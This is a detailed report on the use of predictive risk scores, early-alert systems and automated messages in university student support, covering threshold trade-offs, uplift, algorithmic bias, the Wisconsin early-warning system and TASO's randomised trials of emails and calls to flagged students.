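# Automating student support with machine-learning predictions: human judgement, staff skill and trust, and participatory design

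## Student support work and the predictions used in it

Universities and colleges employ staff to help students choose courses, keep up with their studies and deal with problems that might make them leave. American colleges call these staff academic advisers, and British universities often call them personal tutors or support officers. Their work overlaps enough that this report calls them all advisers. Since the late 2000s, many institutions have also given advisers predictions from a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in the records of past students and uses them to estimate how likely each current student is to fail, fall behind or leave. This estimate is called a risk score. When a student's score or behaviour crosses a set limit, the software puts a flag, also called an alert, on that student. An adviser may then contact the student, or the software may do so itself.

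### What advisers do

EdNC's *The state of advising at NC community colleges*, a survey article from a North Carolina education news outlet, describes how the state's Surry Community College advises students from first contact to follow-up. A new student first meets a professional adviser, whose main job is advising. Together they choose a programme of study and, if the student wants to transfer to a university later, plan the transfer. The student leaves with a class schedule for the whole year. The college then assigns a second adviser from the teaching staff in the student's subject, who contacts the student a few weeks before classes begin and checks in again after two, six and eight weeks. If an alert comes in because the student is short of food or money, the professional adviser follows it up and connects the student with help.

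Much student support work is small and practical. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University, a large public university in Atlanta. The advisers recorded their meetings using a list of 20 kinds of intervention, meaning any step that staff take to help a student. The list included telling a student to correct a schedule, see an instructor or seek career counselling.

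Colleges differ in whether they expect the student or the adviser to make contact first. In prescriptive advising, the adviser answers the question a student brings. In developmental advising, the adviser works with the student over time on academic, career and personal goals. In proactive advising, which some colleges call intrusive, the adviser seeks the student out. In EdNC's survey, 40% of colleges described their approach as developmental, 40% as proactive and 20% as prescriptive.

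The case for the proactive approach is that many students who need help do not ask for it. Melissa Recknor, an associate dean at Surry, told EdNC that her students "don't always know to ask". Tyton Partners' *Career Readiness and Financial Pressures at the Forefront of Student Support* (2025), which draws on more than 3,000 students and staff at over 825 American institutions, found that fewer than half of students knew that academic advising existed and 29% said they used it, although almost every institution offers it. (Tyton Partners is a consultancy, and software vendors contributed to the study.) Advisers will miss most of these students if they wait to be approached. To make contact first, they have to decide which students to look for, and risk scores are supposed to help with that decision.

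### Why institutions turn to software

Most advisers do not have time to contact every student, which makes the decision about whom to contact more important. EdNC surveyed 22 of North Carolina's 58 community colleges in November and December 2025 and found an average caseload of 258.4 students per adviser. Caseloads ranged from 12, at a small college where only teaching staff advise, to 700. Colleges that use only professional advisers averaged 337.5.

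The overall average probably understates the load on a full-time adviser, because it includes teaching staff who often advise 50 students or fewer. The state's director of advising, Jennifer McLean, said caseloads at most colleges were between 400 and 1,000 students. EdNC also cites an estimate from the advisers' professional association that puts the national median caseload at two-year colleges at 441, but gives no year.

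Each professional adviser at Forsyth Technical Community College has about 450 students. One 20-minute meeting with each student would take 150 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Amy Ball Braswell, who runs student success there, would like caseloads of around 300. She told EdNC that this would require close to 30 advisers. She has 17 and could not add any in a year when enrolment grew by 7%.

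Community college leaders told EdNC that hiring more people would be their first priority for new money, but other surveys suggest that this is unlikely to happen soon. Tyton Partners found that staff shortages were pushing more than 70% of large and public institutions to raise caseloads. *Caseload Alignment for Holistic Advising and Student Success*, from NASPA, an association of student affairs administrators, discusses a 2025 survey in which reducing caseloads came last among the issues listed and only 20% of respondents called it very important. Turnover makes things worse. Nearly a third of the advisers in a survey by Tyton Partners (2024) had been in their post for less than two years, so many students have an adviser who has not known them long.

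Software is therefore common. Flaherty and Custer (2026), in *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers*, report on a survey that the news outlet Inside Higher Ed ran in March and April 2026:

| Use at the institution | Share of technology chiefs reporting it |
|---|---|
| Early-alert and student intervention systems | 72% |
| Student success dashboards for advisers and teaching staff | 52% |
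| Predictive analytics to identify at-risk students early | 54% |
| Predictive analytics for personalised advising and support | 26% |
| No predictive analytics for student success | 17% |

Only 130 people answered, a response rate of 6%, so these figures are rough. They are also hard to reconcile with older ones. *Understanding the Impact of Data-Driven Tools on Advising Practice and Student Support* (Kyte, Atkins and colleagues, 2023) cites surveys in which the share of universities using software to identify students at risk rose from 50% in 2013 to 84% in 2015. It is unlikely that a third of them later stopped using it. The surveys asked different people different questions, and "software to identify students at risk" can include an alert system with no predictive model in it.

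An institution can also own a tool without using it well. In the *2025 Survey of College and University Student Success Administrators* (Flaherty, 2025), 35% of the 204 respondents rated their institution highly effective at using student data to guide decisions.

### What goes into a risk model and what comes out

Klempin, Grant and Ramos (2018), in *Practitioner Perspectives on the Use of Predictive Analytics in Targeted Advising*, describe five kinds of input:

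- facts from before enrolment, such as school grades and demographic background;
- results in college courses;
- answers to surveys about motivation and confidence;
- use of services such as tutoring;
- signs of engagement, such as attendance at campus events.

Many systems also use the number of credits a student has earned, class attendance, and activity in the online learning platform, such as logins and submitted work. The model at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro uses 80 variables, including the distance between the student's home and the campus. Staff can rerun it as often as weekly when new data arrive. Before the first term, a model has little data except a student's background, which includes things the student cannot change. Schechtman and colleagues cite an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, which found that many models used at universities took race as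 an input.

The builders also have to choose which outcome the model predicts, and it must be one the institution already records. Common choices are failing a particular course, not enrolling for the next year, and not graduating within six years. None of these is quite the same as needing help. For example, enrolment records may not distinguish a student who transferred to a better university from one who gave up.

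The builders take several years of records on former students whose outcomes they know, and the program works out which combinations of facts tended to go with leaving. They then test it on other former students whose records it has not yet processed. For a current student, the program produces a score between 0 and 1. If the model is well calibrated, a score of 0.30 means that about 30 in every 100 students with similar records left. The score does not show which 30 left, why they left, or whether a call from an adviser would have kept them. The change in outcome that an intervention causes is called uplift, and it can be very small even for a student at high risk of leaving.

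Advisers rarely work with the raw number a model produces. Greensboro sorts students into ten risk groups. Georgia State's advisers see a predicted level of support inside a vendor's software, but students do not see this prediction. The dashboard that Kyte and colleagues studied at a large public university shows how many risk factors each student has rather than an estimated probability. Forsyth is introducing red, yellow and green tiers based on factors such as grade average. A college could set up such tiers with a simple rule instead of machine learning, and the two can look much alike on an adviser's screen.

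Advisers may have trouble finding out what kind of prediction tool they have. Klempin and colleagues write that most institutions hire an outside vendor, and that some vendors use proprietary models that colleges had little or no part in designing. Kyte and colleagues cite a survey, from the same year, in which most institutions had built their own tools. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though a college that buys a platform and adds its own reports could reasonably give either answer.

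### Three uses of a prediction, and how much people decide

A score has no effect until someone connects it to an action, which can be done in three ways. The first is an automated intervention, in which the software sends the student an email or text message when the score crosses the limit. The second is a report for staff, which may be a dashboard, a list of names or a note on a student's record. The third is a change in how the institution organises its work. Forsyth's tiers are an example, since "red" students will get more frequent outreach than the others and advisers' weeks will have to change.

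Data can also shape a whole programme. EDUCAUSE Review's *Preventing a Winter of Disillusionment* (2020) describes how Utah State University analysed a scheme that rewarded new students for attending campus events. Students who took part were 2.7% more likely to stay than similar students who did not, and the benefit was largest among those most at risk of leaving. The student affairs office took over the scheme when its funding was in doubt. However, the students chose to take part, so their motivation may explain some of the difference in retention.

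Each of these uses can leave more or less to human judgement. Engineers have graded automation in this way since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Four steps are enough for student support:

1. Staff see information. The dashboard in Kyte and colleagues' study puts a student's grades, registration status and background on one page, and the adviser decides whether any of it calls for action.
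2. Staff receive a recommendation. Georgia State's software alerts an adviser when a student registers for a class that the degree does not require. In effect it recommends a correction to the schedule, which the adviser can take up or leave.
3. Staff approve a prepared action. The software drafts an email to a student who has missed two weeks of classes, for instance, and an adviser reads it, edits it and presses send.
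4. The system acts alone. Some products send alerts directly to students, or steer them towards courses in which the model expects them to do well, and no member of staff looks at the individual case.

Steps 2 and 3 are semi-automated, meaning that the software proposes or prepares something and the institution expects a person to decide. How much that person actually decides depends on working conditions, and an adviser with two hundred drafts to approve in a morning may in practice be working at step 4.

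### From early-alert forms to language models

Early alerts began as paper forms that lecturers sent to the advising office when they noticed that a student had stopped coming to class. Electronic versions are still in use. At Northern Arizona University, according to Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction*, teaching staff flag concerns about attendance, participation and grades early in the term, and the flags go directly to advisers. These alerts work only if a busy lecturer notices a problem and takes the time to report it.

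In 2007, Purdue University in Indiana began piloting Course Signals, a system that automated the work of noticing which students were at risk in a course. It calculated each student's risk level from their marks so far, activity in the online learning platform, earlier academic record and background. The student saw a red, yellow or green light, and the instructor chose what message to send with it. Purdue's researchers later reported that students who took two or more Course Signals courses stayed at the university at much higher rates than students who took none. The result attracted wide attention and helped make the case for similar products.

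In 2013 the educational technologist Mike Caulfield pointed out that the causation could be reversed, with students taking more Course Signals courses because they stayed enrolled. Students who leave early have had few chances to take a second one. Alfred Essa, a specialist in learning analytics, then simulated courses that had no effect and found the same kind of pattern.

For example, suppose that 1,000 students enrol, that 200 leave after the first year, and that each enrolled student has a 50% chance in each of two years of taking one course with a warning system that has no effect. Students who leave can take at most one such course, so the roughly 200 who take two have all stayed. About 300 students take none, and 100 of those have left. Retention is therefore 100% among students who took two of the courses and 67% among those who took none, even though the system did nothing. Colleges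 could not tell from the retention comparison whether Course Signals kept students enrolled. This does not prove that Course Signals was useless, and the lights may still have helped students within a single course.

Georgia State introduced its advising system in 2012, after analysing ten years of its own records and identifying more than 800 risk factors that trigger alerts to advisers. Klempin and colleagues record that the university hired 42 advisers at the same time, cutting the number of students per adviser from over 700 to 300. Graduation rates rose, and the university became the press's standard example of what prediction could do, but the smaller caseloads might well have helped students without any model. A randomised trial that began there in 2016 could test alerts and intensive advising together, but not the alerts on their own.

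The newest tools use language models, the technology behind chatbots. They produce text, such as a draft reply to a student's email, whereas earlier systems produced scores. Advisers have been slow to adopt them. In Tyton Partners' 2025 study, 10% of frontline staff used generative AI for their work and 3% used the AI features in their advising software. Those who didn't use the tools often distrusted them, had no training in them or found them poorly connected to other systems. A year later, Flaherty and Custer found that AI was still relatively rare in advising and support, and only 14% of technology chiefs named that area as one where AI had delivered the most tangible value.

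## How a risk score becomes a list of students to contact

Suppose a model gives a second-year chemistry student a risk score of 0.42. His college has set the threshold for flagging students at 0.35, so the software flags him. A routing rule then sends the flag to the adviser for chemistry students, whereas a flag about an unpaid bill would go to the financial aid office. The adviser gets a task in her queue to call the student within five working days. If she misses the deadline, the software notifies her manager. After the call, she closes the task by choosing a code from a menu, such as "meeting booked", "left voicemail" or "no action needed".

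The closing code may be the college's only record of what it did about the flag, and it can fail to show whether the student got help. For example, staff can close a task with "Left voicemail" even if the student never rings back. Counting closed tasks therefore measures how busy staff are rather than how many students they helped.

The list also depends on when the data arrive. Fiorini, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Analytics the Ethical Way*, describe the system they run at Indiana University's Indianapolis campus, which updates its predictions every two weeks and gives advisers a list of students in order of priority. They found that instructors' reports on students strongly predicted final grades when submitted by the end of week 3. The campus had not required these reports until week 6, so the provost moved the deadline for lower-level courses to the start of week 4.

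### Where to set the threshold

A system that flags students makes two kinds of error. A false alarm is a flagged student who would have been fine without help, and a missed student is one who left without ever being flagged. Three measures describe how often these errors happen:

- Sensitivity is the share of the students who would leave that the system flags.
- Specificity is the share of the students who would stay that the system leaves alone.
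- Precision is the share of flagged students who would in fact leave.

An invented university has 10,000 students, of whom 1,000 will leave this year if nobody helps them. Its system has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.85. It flags 600 of the 1,000 leavers and misses 400. It also flags 15% of the 9,000 students who would stay, which adds 1,350 false alarms. Fewer than a third of the 1,950 students on the list would leave, even though the system classifies most students correctly. This share, called precision, is low because there are nine times as many stayers as leavers, so even a small error rate among stayers produces many false alarms.

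Calling the 1,950 students on the list would still reach 600 leavers, compared with about 195 if staff called the same number of students at random. But if staff can make 100 calls a week, the list will take them 19.5 weeks, which is longer than most terms, so some students at the bottom will have left before anyone calls them.

The university can shorten the list by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more students. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two use invented but plausible figures for the same model.

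| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Leavers flagged | False alarms | Leavers missed | Precision | Weeks of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.80 | 0.65 | 800 | 3,150 | 200 | 20% | 39.5 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.85 | 600 | 1,350 | 400 | 31% | 19.5 |
| High | 0.40 | 0.95 | 400 | 450 | 600 | 47% | 8.5 |

The right row depends on what happens after a student is flagged. An unnecessary email takes almost no effort to send, so a low threshold may suit emails. Advisers' time is scarce, so meetings with them may call for a high one. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how to use staff time and which errors matter more, and it is not obvious that the people who build the model should make that decision.

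Either a more accurate model or more staff would ease the trade-off. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), a largely theoretical paper that uses Wisconsin's schools as one example, finds that expanding screening capacity does more good than improving predictions, except when the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Most student-risk models fall between those extremes, so a college with a passable model and a 19-week list would probably benefit more from hiring people to call students than from hiring data scientists to improve the model.

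### Risk and uplift

All of this assumes that the students most likely to leave are the ones to call first. That can waste a good deal of effort. What a college needs to know is the uplift, which is the expected outcome with the intervention minus the expected outcome without it. If *Y* is 1 when a student stays and 0 when the student leaves, and *x* is what the college knows about the student, then:

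uplift(*x*) = E[*Y* with the intervention | *x*] − E[*Y* without the intervention | *x*]

In a hypothetical example, a call from an adviser lowers the risk of leaving from 80% to 78% for one group of students and from 40% to 30% for another. A hundred calls would prevent two students from leaving in the first group and ten in the second. But ranking by risk puts the first group at the top of the list, and a threshold of 0.50 would leave the second group off it.

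Contacting students with a 40% risk of leaving might help more than contacting those at 80%. Some students at 80% have already taken a full-time job or stopped coming to class, so a phone call comes too late, while students at 40% may still be making up their minds. However, uplift, the reduction in risk that help produces, cannot be larger than the risk itself. A student whose risk is 2% can gain at most two percentage points, so it makes sense to skip students who are almost certain to stay. For other students, a college cannot work out the uplift from the risk score.

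A college then has to measure uplift, the difference a call makes to a student's outcome, which is harder than measuring risk. No college can observe the same student both with and without a call, so it has to compare similar students who did and did not get one, preferably in a randomised trial. Finding out whether calls help some groups more than others takes many more students than estimating one average effect. Some may also object that ranking by uplift is unfair because it can pass over the students in most trouble. One reply is that a low uplift is a reason to offer those students something other than a phone call.

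The factors that predict dropout can also differ from those that cause it. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026), a preprint on an engineering programme, estimates that repeating the gateway algebra course directly raised dropout by 12.7 percentage points, and that falling behind in building early "academic capital" had a substantially larger effect. The variables most strongly associated with dropout were not the ones that would reduce it most efficiently if changed. These estimates come from student records rather than an experiment, so they depend on the causal model's assumptions.

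### Why an accurate prediction does not pick the right help

Uplift concerns one intervention at a time, but a college usually has several to choose from. Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, asked when an accurate prediction helps to choose between them. In their example, some students struggle because they are working several jobs and need financial aid, and others lack the necessary mathematics and need tutoring. Midterm grades may predict well which students will leave, but they don't show which kind of help a student needs. A diagnostic calculus test is more useful for identifying students who need a tutor, even though it predicts leaving less accurately.

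The simplest version of their model has two hidden factors, and a student succeeds only if both are in order. Suppose there are 1,600 students, each with a 25% chance of lacking time and, independently, a 25% chance of lacking the mathematics. Then 900 students will succeed, 300 lack only time, 300 lack only the mathematics and 100 lack both. The college can give each student aid or tutoring, but not both, and either one costs 0.3 of the value of one student's success. The table shows the best the college can do with each of three pieces of knowledge.

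| What the college knows about each student | Accuracy in predicting success or failure | Students who get help | Students who succeed because of it | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the student will fail | 100% | 700 | 300 | 90 |
| Whether the student has enough time | 81% | 400 | 300 | 180 |
| Whether the student has time but lacks the mathematics | 75% | 300 | 300 | 210 |

With a perfect prediction, the college knows exactly which 700 students will fail but not why. If it tutors all of them, it helps the 300 who lacked only the mathematics and wastes 400 places. If it knows instead who is short of time, it can give aid to those 400 students, of whom 300 benefit. This last measurement in the table is the best guide to action, although it is the worst of the three at predicting failure. Liu and colleagues call it a pivotal measurement, meaning one that identifies students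 for whom a particular action will be enough.

They also prove a general result for cases in which every factor, and the outcome, is either good or bad. In these cases, predicting the outcome is the best guide to action only if a single action would turn failure into success for every student who would otherwise fail. This is sometimes true, as when students lose their places only because they forget to submit a form, and all they need is a reminder. But the reasons for leaving university are mostly more varied. Combining the prediction with other measurements does not usually help either, because the college could normally do better by replacing the prediction with a more diagnostic measurement.

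The model makes strong assumptions, including that the college knows how each factor affects the outcome and acts directly on what it has measured. In practice, an adviser often talks to the student before offering anything, and that conversation helps diagnose the problem. A risk score may then be good enough for choosing whom to call, especially since advisers learn things that student records lack, such as the personal circumstances and money troubles that Schechtman and colleagues found in advisers' notes. The result is strongest as a criticism of systems that use a score to give everyone the same message or service without that conversation.

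### Wisconsin's early-warning system

The most thorough study of whether flags improve outcomes comes from Wisconsin's public schools. The state's Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 to raise graduation rates and narrow the gaps between groups. The system estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time from more than 40 facts, including race, family income, test scores and school size. For *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues obtained the department's data and models and followed about 215,000 pupils whom the system had scored in eighth grade.

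The system sorted pupils well. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk, just under 70% of those at high risk and about 90% statewide. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen graduate as lower risk than a randomly chosen non-graduate, was 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating on time, but pupils with better scores did graduate more often. Because most pupils labelled high risk still graduated on time, the label's precision was only about 30%, much the same as in the invented example above.

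Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the label helped. For most pupils, the system added about 0.03 to the predicted probability of graduating and gave a high-risk label if the result was still below 0.785. Pupils just below and just above that threshold were almost identical, but only those below it got the label and the priority that was supposed to come with it. If the label led to useful help, pupils just below the threshold should have graduated at a higher rate than those just above it.

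The graduation rate jumped at the line by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. That would be a large effect for a label, about the same as the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the line to count, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points. At the other line, between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The results are therefore consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or none. The design measures the effect only for pupils near the lines, so it leaves open whether the label helped those at much higher risk.

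Nobody can say what help, if any, produced the jump. The department advised schools to look at high-risk pupils first but did not require it, and about two-thirds of districts logged on to see the scores in a given year. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on a score, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. The paper also reports that the system ran until 2023, and that the department maintained its predictions could lead to interventions that prevent dropout.

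Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, then used each to select the 11% of pupils at highest predicted risk, the same share the state labelled high risk. Of the pupils selected with the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected with the school and district model. They argue that an intervention that raised on-time graduation by five percentage points would do as much good in either group, and that the state could therefore target schools instead of pupils. Five high schools out of more than 500 accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting whole schools is also "much more actionable", and the team notes in the paper that it allows remedies such as smaller classes.

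The argument assumes that uplift is equal, meaning that help works equally well in both groups, but the study could not test this. School-level targeting also overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. It works in Wisconsin because poverty and race divide the state's districts so sharply, so Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to very different places such as New York City. Within a single university, the nearest equivalent might be to fix the courses that many students fail, but we cannot tell from the Wisconsin data how well that would work.

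### What happens to the model over time

A model trained on past students becomes less accurate as the students and the institution change. One cause is covariate drift, a change in the mix of students, for example because a university starts to admit more part-time students. Another is concept drift, in which the same data come to indicate something different about a student. If lecturers start posting recordings online, a student with few library visits and many logins may no longer be in difficulty. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Analytics for Early Identification of At-Risk Students and Feedback Intervention*, note that models often become less accurate on new cohorts unless they are retrained, although their own model still performed well in the following year's course.

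Retraining helps, but the institution has to wait for outcomes. Wisconsin built new models every year from the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes it knew. Because pupils take four years to finish high school, the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Perdomo and colleagues found an AUC of 0.80, lower than the 0.86 the system's designer had estimated earlier. A university that predicts six-year graduation would face an even longer delay, but one that predicts failure in a single course can retrain every term.

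Successful help can also make a retrained model underestimate risk. Suppose 100 students miss the first two assignments, and 60 of them would leave without help. The model correctly gives each student a score of 0.60, advisers call them all, and only 30 leave. The college's records now show that 30% of students with this pattern leave. When the college retrains the model on those records, students with the same pattern in the next cohort get a score of 0.30. This understates their risk without help, because the records include the effect of the advisers' calls. If the threshold for contact is 0.35, nobody calls these students, and 60 of every 100 leave.

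Successful outreach also makes a good system look inaccurate. In the example, the model flagged 100 students and 70 of them stayed. An evaluator would count those 70 as false alarms, but 30 of them stayed because of the call. Perdomo and colleagues write that a high-risk prediction should be self-negating, meaning that it should prompt help that stops it from coming true. An institution can correct for this effect only if it records which students got help and what kind, so that it can train the model on what happens without help. Some institutions could also leave a small random group without the extra outreach, though they would have to justify that to the students concerned. Wisconsin had no record of interventions, so it could not tell whether its model had become outdated or its predictions had prompted useful help.

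### Errors that fall unevenly

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, tested this with a national survey that followed Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. They trained several kinds of model to predict which of the students who went on to four-year colleges would have a bachelor's degree eight years after their expected high school graduation. The inputs were ones colleges commonly use, such as grades, family background and features of the school.

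The models were less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. Among students who succeeded, the models were more likely to have predicted failure for those who were Black or Hispanic, which in a support system means more false alarms. Most of the earlier studies that Gándara and colleagues reviewed had found the same. Gándara and colleagues then tried standard techniques for reducing bias, some of which adjust the training data and some the training process. Adjusting the training process narrowed the gaps in predicted success, but no technique removed the gaps in accuracy. Anahideh told Education Week (2024) that the failure of these common techniques was the surprising result. Adding more examples of successful students from different backgrounds was not enough either, partly because inputs such as admission test scores are closely linked to race. The models did not use current data on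 attendance or coursework, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in a system that updates every week.

In 2021, The Markup investigated Navigate, software from the company EAB whose models used race as an input. More than 500 institutions used Navigate, including Georgia State. *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) reports that, in data from four large public universities, Navigate rated Black students as high risk at two to four times the rate of White students. In several cases race was a "high impact predictor", one of the variables with the most influence on the score. Some administrators, including at Texas A&M, had not known that the model used race.

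Black students at those universities may also have left more often, so these ratios alone do not show that the scores were wrong. The experts The Markup spoke to were worried about how the scores were used. Navigate showed advisers how a student's risk would fall if the student changed to a "less risky" subject, and this could lead advisers to steer Black students away from science and mathematics.

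In reply, EAB said that its partner institutions held different views on demographic data and that it was reviewing the matter with them. Texas A&M said it would stop showing the scores to advisers and asked EAB for models without race. The University of Houston changed nothing. The University of Massachusetts Amherst appeared to have hidden the scores from some users but would not confirm it, and four other universities did not respond.

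Removing race from a model's inputs may not achieve much. Iris Palmer of the think tank New America told The Markup that a model can infer race from a combination such as postcode, school and family income. Two studies that Gándara and colleagues cite, one at a large research university and one at Virginia's community colleges, found that leaving out sensitive characteristics barely changed accuracy. The racial gaps also largely persisted in the university study.

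In Wisconsin, the unfairness seems to have gone in the opposite direction. Among pupils who had an 80% chance of graduating, White pupils had a score of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.60, so a school that contacted the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached the White pupils sooner. Perdomo and colleagues found the same pattern for pupils with disabilities and those from poorer families. Which students are harmed by such errors depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to tutoring, students whose risk the system underestimates lose out, but if it leads to advice to drop engineering, the system harms students whose risk it overestimates.

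Institutions can check for such differences before they use a model. At Indiana, Fiorini and colleagues compare the model's true positive rates between demographic groups and correct the model if the gap is too large. This test is useful but covers only one kind of error, and a model can pass several such tests and still treat groups differently. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.85 in each of two groups, and that 20% of the first group would leave and 10% of the second. Half of the flagged students in the first group would leave, but only 31% of those in the second. An adviser who gives every flag the same weight will spend a larger share of her time on false alarms in the second group than in the first, although the error rates are identical.

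## Automated messages sent to flagged students

Sending automated messages is the cheapest way for a university to act on a list of flagged students, and it can reach everyone on the list on the same day. Finding out whether the messages help is much harder. The best British evidence comes from five randomised trials commissioned by TASO, a charity that acts as England's evidence centre for student outcomes in higher education.

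### How a message is built

TASO's *Delivering student engagement interventions using learning analytic data* (2024) describes how Sheffield Hallam University chose which students would get automated messages in autumn 2022. The university's software gave each student red, amber or green ratings in every module for attendance and online activity. Fourteen days without activity, for example, meant a red rating. Twice in the term, staff exported the ratings to a spreadsheet and picked out the students whose overall rating was red. The university flagged students with a fixed rule rather than a machine-learning prediction, so the trial there tested what the university did after a flag, not the quality of a risk model.

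Staff then filled in a form for each student, and the software sent an email from a template. The student's name was the only personal detail, and the email did not list the classes the student had missed. The university wrote that the student "may not have been fully engaging" with the course, gave missed classes or unused library resources as possible examples, and added that the student was not in any trouble. The email also included links to advisers and wellbeing services. It was signed by the Student Success and Engagement Team, with no individual's name.

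Half of the flagged students also got a text message at least a day after the email and a phone call the following week. If a student did not pick up, the caller left a voicemail and tried again, making up to three attempts in the first round and two in the second, when the list was longer. Students who got only the email heard nothing more from the team. Their academic advisers received a notice that the university had contacted the student and that the advisers did not need to do anything.

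At Nottingham Trent University, a central team emails and calls students only after their first and second alerts in a term, and passes any further alerts to administrators in the student's school (Cox, 2024, *Randomised control trial of the Contact and Engagement Service*). Before contacting anyone, the team removes students who are on placement, have left or have opted out, and those whose tutors say they should not be contacted. In autumn 2022 these filters removed 1,144 of 3,351 first alerts, about a third.

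### An email alone, or an email and a call

TASO's *Using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* (2024) reports that until recently there was almost no causal evidence from Britain on such messages. TASO therefore paid for a trial at each of these two universities in autumn 2022, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation, analysed the results.

Nottingham Trent's system raises an alert when a student has no recorded activity in any of seven sources, such as class registers, online logins and library loans, for 10 days in first year or 14 days in later years. TASO's *Final analysis report Learning analytics Randomised controlled trials (Nottingham Trent University)* (2023) covers 2,207 students who triggered an alert. Of these, 1,045 got an email telling them to expect a call, and staff then tried to reach them up to twice. The other 1,162 got an email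 inviting them to request a call, and only 50 did.

The Sheffield Hallam trial was smaller. TASO's *Final analysis report Learner analytics Randomised Controlled Trial (Sheffield Hallam University)* (2023) compares 256 flagged students who were due an email, a text and a call with 258 who got only the email. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the standard errors in the two reports. The differences are adjusted for students' backgrounds.

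| University and outcome | Email and call | Email only | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham Trent: engagement rating from 1 to 5, next 10 days | 1.77 | 1.78 | 0.02 (−0.04 to 0.08) |
| Nottingham Trent: same rating, first four weeks of next term | 2.24 | 2.28 | −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.03) |
| Nottingham Trent: share of timetabled sessions attended | 13% | 14% | −0.1 points (−2.1 to 1.9) |
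| Sheffield Hallam: share of ratings that were red, week 9 | 58% | 58% | 0.3 points (−4.0 to 4.6) |
| Sheffield Hallam: share of ratings that were red, week 12 | 47% | 45% | 1.3 points (−4.2 to 6.8) |

*Learning analytics are a part of the what works toolkit*, published by the British higher education news and comment site Wonkhe, calls engagement in the two groups "pretty much identical", which is fair. At Nottingham Trent, even the top of the first interval is about a tenth of a standard deviation, so calling everyone made at most a small difference to the average student in the following days.

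The effect could be larger for students who spoke to someone, because only 41% of the call group answered, compared with 3% of the email group. If any benefit came entirely from answered calls, the first interval would be consistent with a gain of up to about 0.2 points for each student who answered. The two groups also may not have been fully comparable, because the filters removed 37% of alerts in the call group and 32% in the email group, a wider gap than chance would usually produce.

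Staff in the Sheffield Hallam trial made 213 of their 307 calls in a second round, after emails sent on 23 and 24 November. That was already week 9, when the main outcome was measured, so the week 12 figure is the better test. It shows no benefit either. Neither trial provides much evidence about dropping out, because only five of the Sheffield Hallam students withdrew that term and Nottingham Trent's withdrawal figures were not ready in time for the analysis.

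Both universities emailed every student in the trial, so the results cannot show whether the email works. Suppose half of the students in each group start coming to class again. The trials would produce the same figures whether half would have come back without any contact, in which case neither the email nor the call achieved anything, or only 30% would have, in which case both were useful.

A rise in engagement after the email does not settle this. Nottingham Trent's average engagement rating was higher the next term in both groups, but the university had picked these students when they were not engaging, and some of them would have recovered anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. The support given to the email group also changed, because the ethics committee had approved the trial on condition that staff called every student who triggered a second alert. By the next term, many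 students in the email group had been due a call as well.

The universities also interviewed students and staff. Cox reports that the 13 students interviewed at Nottingham Trent often said they felt valued by the university. Some had gone to see their tutors or attended more classes after the call. Sheffield Hallam interviewed six students, five of them from the call group, and one said it "felt good to know that the university cared". After the calls, 71 students attended at least one support appointment, but the university did not record appointments in the email group, so the two groups can't be compared on this measure.

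These students had volunteered in return for shopping vouchers and are unlikely to be typical of people who have stopped engaging. Still, those in the call group told Sheffield Hallam that they could not remember the emails, which matters for interpreting the trial. Five people's memories are not enough to establish that most flagged students ignored the email, but if most did, the email-only group was close to a group with no contact, and the calls did little for engagement either.

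### Messages about wellbeing

Universities had begun to treat low engagement as a sign of poor wellbeing and to send disengaged students links to wellbeing services. TASO's next three trials, in autumn 2024, tested this more specific approach. Baraki, Hume and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving student wellbeing using analytics* that none of the three trials found a measurable effect on academic engagement, but the trials differ a good deal in design and in what they can show.

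The University of East Anglia randomly assigned 3,631 students, half to its usual email of about 700 words and half to a version of about 100 words. It then emailed the 1,213 who had attended less than 60% of their classes in the first five weeks. Of those sent the short email, 28% clicked a link to confirm that they had read it, compared with 8% of those sent the long one. Later attendance and online logins did not differ between the two groups, so making the email more readable was not enough to bring students back. The trial had no group without an email, so it could not show whether sending one helps. The timing may also have been poor, since a student who stopped attending in week 1 heard nothing until week 7.

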